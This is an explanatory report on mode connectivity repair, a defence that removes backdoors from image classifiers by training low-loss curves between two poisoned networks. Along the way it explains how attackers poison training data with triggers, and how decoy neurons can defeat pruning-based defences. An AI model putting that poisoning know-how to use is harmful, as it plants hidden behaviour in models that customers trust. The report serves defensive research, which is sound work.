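# Mode connectivity repair: removing backdoors from neural networks with trained low-loss curves

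## Backdoored models and the problem of repairing them

Mode connectivity repair (MCR) is a method for removing a backdoor from a neural network. An attacker plants a backdoor during training so that the network gives the attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and works normally otherwise. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed MCR in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, working with image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The method relies on the earlier discovery that a curve of well-performing networks can join two trained ones.

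An image classifier is a network of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines how each neuron responds to the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions on the training images are from those images' labels. Training does not check whether the labels are correct, so anyone who supplies some of the training images, or who runs the training for a customer, can train extra behavior into the network.

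### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the standard example of a backdoor attack. In principle, an attacker could place a second network beside the first that only detects the trigger, and add a final layer that overrides the first network's answer when the trigger is present. But the customer usually specifies the architecture (the number and size of the layers) and would notice the addition. The attacker therefore needs weights that make the ordinary architecture perform both tasks, and can find them by poisoning the training data.

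Gu and colleagues first did this with a classifier of handwritten digits. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image or a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is dark in all the clean images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. Then they copied a random fraction of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, labeled them with the outputs they wanted from the network, and trained it on the original images and the copies together. The shape of the digit predicts the right label for the ordinary images but the wrong one for the poisoned copies, so the network can only reduce its loss on the copies by using the corner. Since the trigger never appears in the ordinary images, one set of weights can fit both kinds of image.

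The attacker also has to choose the wrong label. In the single-target attack of Gu and colleagues, triggered images of one digit are given the label of another, such as 7s labelled as 2s. In their all-to-all attack, every triggered digit gets the label of the next digit up, so a 3 with the bright pixel is labelled 4. Zhao and colleagues used a similar procedure, putting the trigger on 10% of the training images and changing their labels. Their single-target attack assigns every triggered image to class 1, and their all-targets attack shifts each image's label to the next class, as all-to-all does. The all-targets attack is harder to learn because the network still has to recognise the object before it can give the prescribed wrong answer, whereas for the single-target attack it can learn a shortcut from the corner patch to class 1.

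A trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign detector using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, then tested it by sticking a Post-it on a stop sign near their office.

Later work on repair uses several other attacks besides BadNets, and they differ mostly in what the trigger looks like:

- Blended: a second picture lies faintly over the whole image, like a watermark. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced it so that people would hardly notice the trigger.
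- SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack): invisible noise, different in every image, that encodes a short string of text, as Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, designed it.
- LF (low frequency): a smooth pattern without the abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes that give many other triggers away, from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021).
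- Label-consistent: a small patch, but only on training images that really belong to the target class, so that every label looks right. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, make those images hard to classify, which pushes the network to rely on the patch.

Exact settings vary between experiments. In the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, which documents a widely cited set of comparisons, the BadNets trigger is a pure white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner. The Blended trigger is a Hello Kitty picture mixed in at a strength of 0.2, so each pixel of the poisoned image is 80% original and 20% Hello Kitty.

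### Two measures of a repair

Researchers judge a repair by the network's clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the network classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered test images that it classifies as the attacker wants. A defender wants to lower the ASR while keeping clean accuracy high.

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is "truck". The backdoored network classifies 930 clean images correctly, a clean accuracy of 93%. To measure the ASR, the tester stamps the trigger on the 900 images that do not show trucks. The tester leaves out the real trucks because a correct answer on them would look like a successful attack. The network labels 882 of the 900 as trucks, an ASR of 98%. After a repair, the tester runs both checks again. The network classifies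 910 clean images correctly and labels 27 of the 900 triggered images as trucks. Clean accuracy has fallen from 93% to 91% and the ASR from 98% to 3%, which most people would call a good repair.

Neither clean accuracy nor ASR means much without the other. A network that labels every picture "cat" has an ASR of 0% but a clean accuracy of only 10%. Even a network without a backdoor is unlikely to have an ASR of exactly 0%, because it will sometimes misclassify a van as a truck.

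Many comparisons report only clean accuracy and ASR, which don't show whether a repaired network classifies triggered images correctly. An image that the network no longer labels "truck" may still get another wrong label. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. If the repaired network in the example labels 792 of the 900 triggered images correctly, its robust accuracy is 88%. The network assigns another 81 to wrong classes other than "truck". The trigger no longer produces the attacker's label for these images, but it may still be disturbing the network.

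In the all-targets attack, the target label varies from image to image, so a triggered image counts towards the ASR only if the network gives it the label that the attacker's rule prescribes. In the original MCR paper, Zhao and colleagues instead plot the error rate on triggered images, which measures how often the attack fails, so higher values are better for the defender.

### What the defender has to work with

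The defender in this literature has a trained model from elsewhere and wants to use it. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who either pays an outside company to train a network or downloads one from a public library and adapts it. In the journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined two popular libraries of the time, the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras collection, and found vulnerabilities in both that would let an attacker swap in a backdoored model during the download.

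A careful customer will test the model on their own images before accepting it, and will reject it if its accuracy is poor. Gu and colleagues therefore list good accuracy on ordinary images as one of the attacker's two goals. The customer's test images do not contain the trigger, so the test does not reveal the backdoor.

Those images are still the main resource for a repair. This report calls them clean repair data, meaning a small set of correctly labelled examples that the defender trusts (Zhao and colleagues call it "bonafide data"). The set may contain anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand images, usually too few to train a good network from scratch, so the defender wants to rescue the downloaded one. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) describe access to a clean holdout set as a standard assumption in the literature, and they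 classify nearly 60% of the defences as methods that start after training has finished. The defender also has the model's weights and can change them. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the defender may have two possibly tampered models, or only one.

The defender does not have the trigger, and may not even know that there is one. Computing an ASR requires stamping the trigger on test images, so during a repair the defender can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR. Yet every repair method has some setting that trades one against the other, such as how long to retrain, how much of the network to cut away or, in MCR, which network on the curve to keep. The defender has to choose this setting from clean accuracy alone, or follow a rule fixed in advance. Researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so they can measure both numbers at every setting. If they then report the setting with the lowest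 ASR, they are using information that a real defender would not have.

### Fine-tuning

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the whole backdoored network further on the clean repair data. The learning rate is usually smaller than in the original training, which makes the steps shorter, since good weights should lie close by. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) fine-tuned AlexNet, an image network of moderate size, in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take six days or more. Defenders hope the backdoor will fade because no clean example rewards it, but no clean example penalises it either, and Liu and colleagues explain why it can therefore survive. In the networks they studied, a neuron outputs zero unless its combined input is positive. If the neurons that recognise the trigger output zero on every clean image, changing their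 weights would not change the loss, so the training procedure leaves them as they are. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor only if some of its neurons also respond to clean images.

### Pruning by weight size and pruning by activation

The other standard repair is pruning, which removes parts of the network and then retrains the rest. In an image network the parts are usually filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across its input to map where a feature occurs. There are two common ways to choose which filters to remove, and papers that compare MCR with "pruning" do not all use the same one.

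Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, rank the filters in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights, s = Σ|w|. They delete the filters with the smallest sums, along with the feature maps those filters produce and the weights in the next layer that apply to those maps. Then they retrain the smaller network to recover the lost accuracy. They reason that filters with small weights tend to produce weak outputs, which the network can do without. The ranking requires no data. Li and colleagues designed the method to make networks faster, not more secure, so it does not specifically target backdoors.

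Fine-Pruning (FP), Liu and colleagues' defense against backdoors, ranks neurons by activity instead. The defender runs the clean repair data through the network and records the average output, or activation, of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last layer made of filters). The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and checks clean accuracy after each removal. When accuracy drops below a limit chosen beforehand, the defender stops pruning and fine-tunes what remains. Liu and colleagues' "neurons" are output channels, and each channel comes from one filter, so both methods remove filters.

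Whether pruning removes a backdoor can depend on whether it ranks filters by weight size or by activation on clean images. Suppose a filter has large weights and responds strongly to a white square in the corner but to nothing else. Pruning by weight size would keep this filter, while pruning by activation would remove it early. The reverse could happen to a filter with small weights that responds weakly to almost every picture. In their 2020 comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the weight-size rule of Li and colleagues followed by fine-tuning, while Wu and colleagues implement Fine-Pruning, which ranks by activation, in BackdoorBench. A poor result for one kind of pruning is therefore weak evidence against the other.

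Liu and colleagues worked out how an attacker could exploit ranking by activation. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the ordinary task. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay inactive on clean images. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes only decoys. Fine-Pruning therefore fine-tunes the network after pruning it, which can change the weights of the shared neurons because they are active on clean images.

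The defender has to guess how large an accuracy loss to accept when pruning. Liu and colleagues point out that without the trigger, the defender cannot tell when enough neurons have been removed. BackdoorBench sets a fixed limit, allowing clean accuracy to fall by up to 10% in relative terms during pruning.

Liu and colleagues noted that an attacker might still defeat fine-tuning, because it starts from weights that the attacker chose. If those weights are close to a minimum of the clean-data loss where the backdoor is still present, fine-tuning will settle into that minimum and the backdoor will survive. They suggested first adding random noise to the weights to move them away from the attacker's choice, but left open how much noise this would take. Too much would amount to training from scratch. MCR also moves the network away from the attacker's weights, but along a curve that the defender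 trains to keep the loss on clean data low.

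## Joining two trained networks by a low-loss curve (2018)

The curves in MCR come from research unrelated to security. In early 2018, two groups independently studied the paths between two networks trained separately on the same task. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained simple curves between such networks. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics. Both found that the straight line between two trained networks passes through networks that perform very badly, but a bent path can avoid them almost entirely. Researchers call the existence of such paths mode connectivity, where a mode is a set of weights at which training has settled.

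A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a single point, which makes it possible to draw lines and curves between networks. If the network has a million weights, the point lies in a million-dimensional weight space. Every other point in that space is a network with the same architecture but different weights. Each point also has a loss, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. Two runs from different random starts end at different points, and before 2018 researchers usually pictured each one at the bottom of its own valley, surrounded by high ground.

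### The straight line between two networks

The two trained networks have weights w₁ and w₂. The straight line between them consists of the networks with weights (1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂, where the position t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in w₁ and w₂.

Averaging the weights of two trained networks usually ruins accuracy. Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For two copies of VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, the test error reached 90% at the midpoint of the straight line between their weights, the same as random guessing. The worst errors along the line were 80% for ResNet-158 and 66% for Wide ResNet-28-10, two more modern architectures. Izmailov, Garipov and Wilson note in *Visualizing Mode Connectivity* that the loss along such a line rises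 to the level of an untrained network.

The reason is that a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, since each layer works on the output of the layer before it. A minimal example is a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs a·b·x. With weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), it outputs x, but with their average, (0, 0), it always outputs zero.

The standard measure of how bad the line gets is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines, following earlier work, as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two endpoints:

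max over t of L((1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂) − ½(L(w₁) + L(w₂))

For the VGG-16 pair, the training loss was about 0.04 at the endpoints and 2.57 at its peak, so the barrier was roughly 2.5. An untrained classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3.

### Two simple curves

Garipov and colleagues gave the path a bend by adding one more set of weights, the control point θ. It has the same size as w₁ and w₂, so it is itself a full network. They used two kinds of curve. The quadratic Bézier curve, which is smooth, is

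φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

The polygonal chain with one bend consists of two straight segments, the first from w₁ to θ and the second from θ to w₂:

φ(t) = 2(tθ + (0.5 − t)w₁) for t up to 0.5

φ(t) = 2((t − 0.5)w₂ + (1 − t)θ) for t from 0.5 to 1

In both cases each network on the curve is a weighted average of w₁, θ and w₂. Only the shares change with t.

| Curve | Position t | Share of w₁ | Share of θ | Share of w₂ |
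|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bézier | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Bézier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chain | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Chain | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At t = 0.1, the chain and the Bézier curve use nearly the same mixture, about four fifths of which is the first endpoint. They differ in the middle, where the chain passes through θ itself, so θ has to be a good network. On the Bézier curve, θ never makes up more than half of the mixture, and the curve normally doesn't pass through θ, so θ can be a useless network even when the loss is low along the curve. Zhao and colleagues later used the Bézier curve to repair backdoored models.

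### Training the curve

The endpoints stay fixed throughout, and training changes only θ. The aim is to make the average loss along the whole curve as small as possible. The procedure of Garipov and colleagues, which Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, restate with the starting point written out, goes as follows:

1. Fix w₁ and w₂, and start θ at their average, ½(w₁ + w₂).
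2. Draw a position t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
3. Build the network φ(t) from w₁, θ and w₂.
4. Run a small batch of training images through this network and compute the loss.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Return to step 2 with a new t and a new batch, and repeat until the loss stops improving.

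When θ starts at the average of the endpoints, both curves coincide with the straight line between them, so training starts with a high-loss path and bends it toward lower loss.

Step 5 adds little computation. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to the weights of the network φ(t), and multiplying it by the coefficient of θ in φ(t) gives the gradient with respect to θ. On the Bézier curve this coefficient is 2t(1 − t), which is 0.5 at t = 0.5 but only 0.18 at t = 0.1. Garipov and colleagues found that a pass over the data usually took less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

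Drawing t uniformly in step 2 is a compromise. Treating every stretch of the curve equally would require sampling uniformly by distance along it, but equal steps in t cover unequal distances on a Bézier curve. Sampling by distance means drawing t with a probability proportional to how fast the position on the curve changes at t, which depends on θ. Every update of θ would then change the sampling probabilities as well as the networks, and the gradient would have to account for both. Garipov and colleagues call this gradient intractable for Bézier curves. If t is uniform, the sampling probabilities stay fixed, and the gradients from single draws average out to the true gradient of the quantity being minimised.

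The two averages agree exactly for a chain with two segments of equal length. Garipov and colleagues measured both on the other curves and found them nearly equal, so the choice between them seems to matter little.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y, and its loss on clean data is (x² + y² − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1 and rises to 1 at the centre. Two training runs end at opposite points on this circle, w₁ = (−1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 0).

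The straight line between the two networks runs through the centre of the circle, so its midpoint (0, 0) has a loss of 1. The Bézier curve with θ = (0, 2) has its midpoint at 0.25·(−1, 0) + 0.5·(0, 2) + 0.25·(1, 0) = (0, 1), which lies on the circle and has a loss of 0. At t = 0.25 the shares are 0.5625, 0.375 and 0.0625, which give the network (−0.5, 0.75) with a loss of (0.25 + 0.5625 − 1)², or about 0.035. Averaged over all t, the loss is about 0.53 on the line and 0.025 on the curve.

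The control point (0, 2) has a loss of 9, far higher than anywhere on the straight line, but the loss along the Bézier curve stays well below 9. A chain with the same θ would pass through this point, so it would need a different bend, such as (0, 1).

Training would find a suitable θ from almost any starting point. The one exception is the usual one, θ = (0, 0), where the symmetry of this surface leaves no gradient to move θ up or down, so this example starts at (0, 0.2). If the first draw is t = 0.5, the network is (0, 0.1) and the gradient of its loss is (0, −0.396). Multiplying by θ's share of 0.5 gives (0, −0.198), and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ up to about (0, 0.22). Later draws move θ further up until it settles near (0, 2.1), where the average loss is lowest.

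A nudge downwards would have produced the mirror image of this curve, round the bottom of the circle. Real networks also have many routes between them. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, changing only the random seed. The two bends started at the same point but ended up 29.6 apart in weight space. The endpoints were 50 apart.

The example also shows how sampling t uniformly differs from sampling uniformly by distance along the curve. With θ = (0, 2), a point moves along the curve at a speed of about 4.5 near the ends but only 2 in the middle, so uniform draws of t land more than twice as densely around the middle as near the ends.

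### Recomputing batch normalisation

Many modern image networks contain batch normalisation, which adds a complication. A batch-normalised layer subtracts the mean of its outputs, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The network computes the mean and standard deviation for each batch of images during training, but at test time it normally uses running averages stored during training.

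A network in the middle of the curve has no such averages. Step 2 of the training draws a new t every time, so statistics collected during training would mix the outputs of many different networks. Averaging the statistics of the two endpoints doesn't work either. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of two unrelated inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. The weights are (1, 0) at one endpoint and (0, 1) at the other, so the output has a standard deviation of 1 at both. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so dividing by the endpoints' average of 1 would leave the signal too weak. Errors like this would accumulate from layer to layer.

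Garipov and colleagues therefore choose t, build the network, and run the data through it once more to measure the mean and standard deviation in each layer before testing it. This pass doesn't change any weights, but they have to repeat it for every t, and skipping it could make a good network appear to perform badly.

### What the curves look like in real networks

Garipov and colleagues tested the curves by evaluating networks at 121 evenly spaced values of t. The table gives the highest test error, in percent, that they found on each path. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes.

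| Network and images | Worse endpoint | Straight line | Bézier curve | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

Test error along a Bézier curve was never more than 1.7 percentage points above that of the worse endpoint. The chains did about as well, except the one for the Wide ResNet, where test error reached 10.4% at one point even though every network on the chain classified all the training images correctly. Low loss on the data used to train a curve therefore does not guarantee low error on other images. Zhao and colleagues note that the 2018 curves were trained on the entire training set, which a defender usually doesn't have.

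The curves were about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as the straight lines. Garipov and colleagues also found the effect outside images, when they joined two networks that predict the next word of a text. Test perplexity, for which lower is better, was about 79 at the endpoints and at most 84 along the Bézier curve, but it rose to 616 along the straight line.

These curves might pass only through networks that behave just like one of the endpoints. In many networks, one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output, so weight space contains long paths along which the outputs stay the same. Garipov and colleagues describe a trivial path of this sort for networks without batch normalisation. It shrinks the weights of the first network almost to zero and then grows those of the second from near zero to their trained values. Each network's predicted labels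 stay the same while its weights shrink or grow, so accuracy stays high, but the loss rises substantially.

To rule this out for the trained curves, they combined the predictions of the network at t = 0 with those of a network further along the curve and measured the error of the pair. Combining helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the pair's error started to fall at about t = 0.1. From t = 0.4 onwards, the pair was as accurate as the two independently trained endpoints combined. So the networks on the curve have similar accuracy but get different images wrong, and they begin to differ close to the endpoint.

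Draxler and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different search method. They spaced networks evenly along the straight line between the endpoints and adjusted each one to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the path so that it could not slide towards either endpoint. Wherever the loss still rose between two neighbours, they inserted another network. They aimed to lower the highest loss on the path, whereas Garipov and colleagues lowered the average. For each architecture, they connected ten networks trained from different random starts. On the deep architectures, the test error rose along the paths by at most 0.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.2 for CIFAR-100.

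The "essentially" in their title is needed because the loss does rise along the path. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the training loss rose from 0.043 at the endpoints to 0.298 at the highest point, about seven times as much. That is still far below the 4.6 of an untrained network, and the test error rose by only 2 points. The rise in loss was larger in absolute terms for small, shallow networks and shrank as networks became deeper and wider.

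### Why the paths exist, and how general they are

Draxler and colleagues explain this trend by spare capacity. They describe a tiny network with two hidden neurons that has learned a simple logical rule. Swapping the neurons gives an equivalent network, but every path between the two arrangements passes through a network that misclassifies at least one input. Adding a third neuron removes this obstacle. One can make it a copy of the second neuron, set the second's outgoing weight to zero, and then change the second freely without affecting the output. Repeating these steps completes the swap with no loss. Large networks have many spare neurons, so they plausibly have many such paths.

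*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) develops a related explanation, starting from networks trained with dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so the network learns not to depend on any particular one. The paper also describes a two-layer network, with more weights than it needs, in which some of the best solutions have no low-loss path between them. This counterexample shows that Draxler and colleagues' conjecture that all low-loss points form one connected region can't hold for every network and every solution. Mode connectivity must therefore depend on the kind of solution that ordinary training finds.

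Connectivity seems to be robust for those solutions. Gotmare and colleagues trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change to the recipe, such as batches of 4,000 images instead of 100 or a different optimiser. Within a few passes over the data, they found a high-accuracy chain from the reference network to every variant, although many researchers would have expected some of these changes to lead to separate parts of weight space. Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many networks at once, in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021). *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) called it a misnomer to describe trained networks as local optima.

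### Loss basins

If almost any two trained networks have a low-loss curve between them, finding one tells us little about a particular pair. A stricter test is whether the loss also stays low along the straight line between them. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) reserves the term linear mode connectivity for this case, and notes that researchers now usually reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before testing the line.

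*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) defines a loss basin as a convex region, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The loss inside must be nearly constant, differing from its average by no more than a small amount ε on average, and just beyond the edge it must be at least 2ε above that average. Averaging two networks in the same low-loss basin therefore gives another good network. This definition is stricter than the usual one, since people often call any area of low loss a basin, and mode connectivity would then put nearly all trained networks into the same basin.

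In the two-weight example, the circle of zero loss is connected but is not a basin, because the line between opposite points crosses the centre, where the loss is high. Two points 20 degrees apart on the circle do share a basin for practical purposes, because the loss at the midpoint of the line between them is below 0.001.

Neyshabur and colleagues found both situations in real networks. They took a network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it twice on a new task, such as recognising sketches or reading chest X-rays. The straight line between the two fine-tuned copies showed no barrier. Two networks trained on the new task from random weights did have a barrier between them, even when both runs started from the same weights. On one set of photographs, the fine-tuned copies were also closer together in weight space, at a distance of 193, compared with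 815 for the two networks trained from scratch. Each fine-tuned copy had stayed close to the original network, about 165 away.

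## The 2020 proposal: a curve between two backdoored models

The 2018 curves joined untampered networks. Zhao and colleagues, at Northeastern University and IBM Research, trained the same kind of curve between two backdoored networks and found that most of the networks in its interior had lost the backdoor. They presented the method at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations as "path connection". Pin-Yu Chen, one of the five researchers, also gives the nickname "model sanitizer" in The Next Web's *Scientists found a way to plug adversarial backdoors in deep learning models* (2020). Later work calls it mode connectivity repair, including *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), which notes that the method works for any data format but has limited robustness against various attacks.

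### The procedure

The defender starts with two trained models of the same architecture, either or both of which may contain a backdoor, and a small set of clean repair data. The repair has four steps:

1. Fix the weights of the two models as the endpoints w₁ and w₂ of a quadratic Bézier curve.
2. Train the control point θ on the clean repair data for 100 epochs (passes through the data), drawing positions t at random along the curve.
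3. Measure the clean accuracy of networks at several positions on the curve.
4. Keep one network from the interior and discard everything else, including both endpoints.

Step 2 uses the 2018 algorithm with the same loss but far less data. It also takes little compute. With 2,500 repair images, 100 epochs process 250,000 images, the same as five passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

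As in fine-tuning, the loss doesn't penalise the backdoor, so a curve made entirely of backdoored networks could have an equally low loss. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will disappear, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

The defender also needs a second model. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects in Machine Learning Systems* (Chen, Das and colleagues, 2021), a patent application by four of the five researchers, describes one way to get it when the defender has an untrusted dataset instead of an untrusted model. The defender trains both endpoints on that dataset, using separate parts or different training settings. Both may pick up a backdoor, and the defender then repairs them with a curve trained on trusted examples.

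### The backdoored endpoints

Zhao and colleagues used two architectures, a VGG with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers and a ResNet with 26 layers. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, photographs of house numbers in which the network has to recognise a digit. The trigger was a white block near the bottom right corner.

In the main experiments, both endpoints were trained on the same poisoned dataset, so they shared the same trigger and the same rule for assigning wrong labels. This makes the test fairly demanding, because neither endpoint handles triggered images correctly, so the defender can't get the correct behaviour from either one.

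The table converts the error rates that Zhao and colleagues report for the endpoints into clean accuracy and ASR, in percent.

| Attack and endpoint | CIFAR-10 (VGG): clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 (VGG): ASR | SVHN (ResNet): clean accuracy | SVHN (ResNet): ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target, t = 0 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 94.6 | 99.8 |
| Single-target, t = 1 | 87.0 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 99.8 |
| All-targets, t = 0 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
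| All-targets, t = 1 | 81.0 | 86.4 | 92.5 | 90.8 |

Networks without a backdoor reached about 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96% on SVHN, so most of the endpoints had lost only a few points. In the all-targets attack, the ASR was close to the clean accuracy, as expected, since the attack depends on recognising the object.

The paper states the all-targets rule as i + 1 modulo 9, where i is the true class. Taken literally, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, this gives class 8 the label 0 and class 9 the label 1, so no triggered image gets the label 9. This may be a typo for modulo 10, and it makes little difference to the results.

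The clean repair data came from the original test set, in five sizes from 50 to 2,500 images, so it came from the same collection as the training images and had reliable labels. Zhao and colleagues measured clean accuracy and ASR on 5,000 other test images. The experiments don't cover defenders who gather their own photographs, which might match the training data less closely.

### Clean accuracy and ASR along the curve

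Zhao and colleagues first trained curves between two clean VGG networks on CIFAR-10, to see how much accuracy they would lose by using a small dataset. With 2,500 images, test accuracy along the curve was at most 5 percentage points below that of the endpoints, and with 1,000 images at most 10. The least accurate network was usually near t = 0.5, which they explain as the point farthest from both endpoints. Some loss of accuracy in the middle therefore comes from training the curve on little data, whether or not the endpoints contain a backdoor.

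Between backdoored endpoints, clean accuracy dipped in the same way, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply near the first endpoint. For the VGG on CIFAR-10 under the single-target attack, a curve trained with 2,500 images had an ASR of 99.9% at t = 0 and 1.1% at t = 0.1. Clean accuracy at t = 0.1 was 88%, slightly above the endpoint's 85%. The ASR stayed low through t = 0.9 and rose to 98% at t = 1.

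This is surprising because the first backdoored model still makes up about four fifths of the mixture at t = 0.1, so a modest amount of θ was enough to stop the trigger from working.

In these experiments, the ASR fell only in the first tenth of the curve and rose only in the last tenth. It stayed low everywhere in between, so the midpoint has no special role in removing the backdoor. The midpoint is, however, close to where clean accuracy is worst.

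Zhao and colleagues give more exact figures for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, again under the single-target attack. They trained ten curves with 2,500 repair images. Each curve had a random starting point and a learning rate of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. The table shows the means and standard deviations in percent.

| Position t | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.0 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.2 |
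| 0.6 | 78.8 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |

Moving from t = 0.2 to t = 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 points and barely changes the ASR. With less data, clean accuracy dips further (to 58.8% at t = 0.6 with 250 images), but the ASR stays low there too.

The small standard deviations mean that training the curve gives nearly the same result even when the starting point and learning rate change. The ten runs varied only the training of the curve, so they don't show how much the profile would change with other endpoints or another trigger.

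A network with a low ASR can still give triggered images other wrong labels, so Zhao and colleagues also plotted how often the networks failed to give these images their true label. This error was high at the endpoints, but away from them it roughly tracked the error on clean images. The interior networks therefore mostly classify triggered images correctly, and their accuracy on these images, which BackdoorBench later called robust accuracy, is close to their clean accuracy.

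The ASR also fell in the all-targets attack and in the other combinations of architecture and dataset. All of these experiments used a white block in the corner as the trigger, which is one of the simplest triggers in the literature.

### Choosing a network without seeing the ASR

A defender wants a network just inside the low-ASR range, where clean accuracy is still high, but can't measure the ASR without the trigger and so can't tell where that range begins. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using clean accuracy to estimate distance from the endpoints. Accuracy tends to fall as one moves away from an endpoint, so a drop of a certain size indicates that the network is far enough from the attacker's weights.

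Their rule is to choose a point on the curve with clean accuracy a − Δa, where a is the endpoint's accuracy and Δa is a drop fixed in advance. They recommend a Δa of 6 percentage points if the defender has a full clean test set. If the endpoint in the ResNet experiment classified 90% of clean images correctly, for example, the target would be 84%. This lies between the 87% at t = 0.2 and the 80.5% at t = 0.4, so the defender would keep a network at about t = 0.3.

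Most defenders have no such test set, only the repair data. Accuracy measured on the same images that trained the curve would be misleadingly high, so Zhao and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which they tried with five folds. The defender shuffles the repair data, splits it into five equal groups, trains a curve on four of them and measures accuracy along the curve on the fifth. The defender repeats this until each group has been the test group once, then averages the five accuracies at each position on the curve.

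The averaged accuracies were less stable than those from the full test set but generally followed the same trend. Zhao and colleagues recommend a Δa of 10 points in this case and describe it as the more conservative choice. It is conservative in that the defender, who can't measure accuracy precisely, gives up more of it to be surer of having moved away from the attacker's weights.

Zhao and colleagues chose the 6-point figure by looking at the ASR in their own results and picking a drop that was large enough for every attack they had tried. A later defender can apply it without knowing the trigger, but it may not be large enough for other attacks. If another backdoor survives further along the curve, the defender cannot detect it from clean accuracy.

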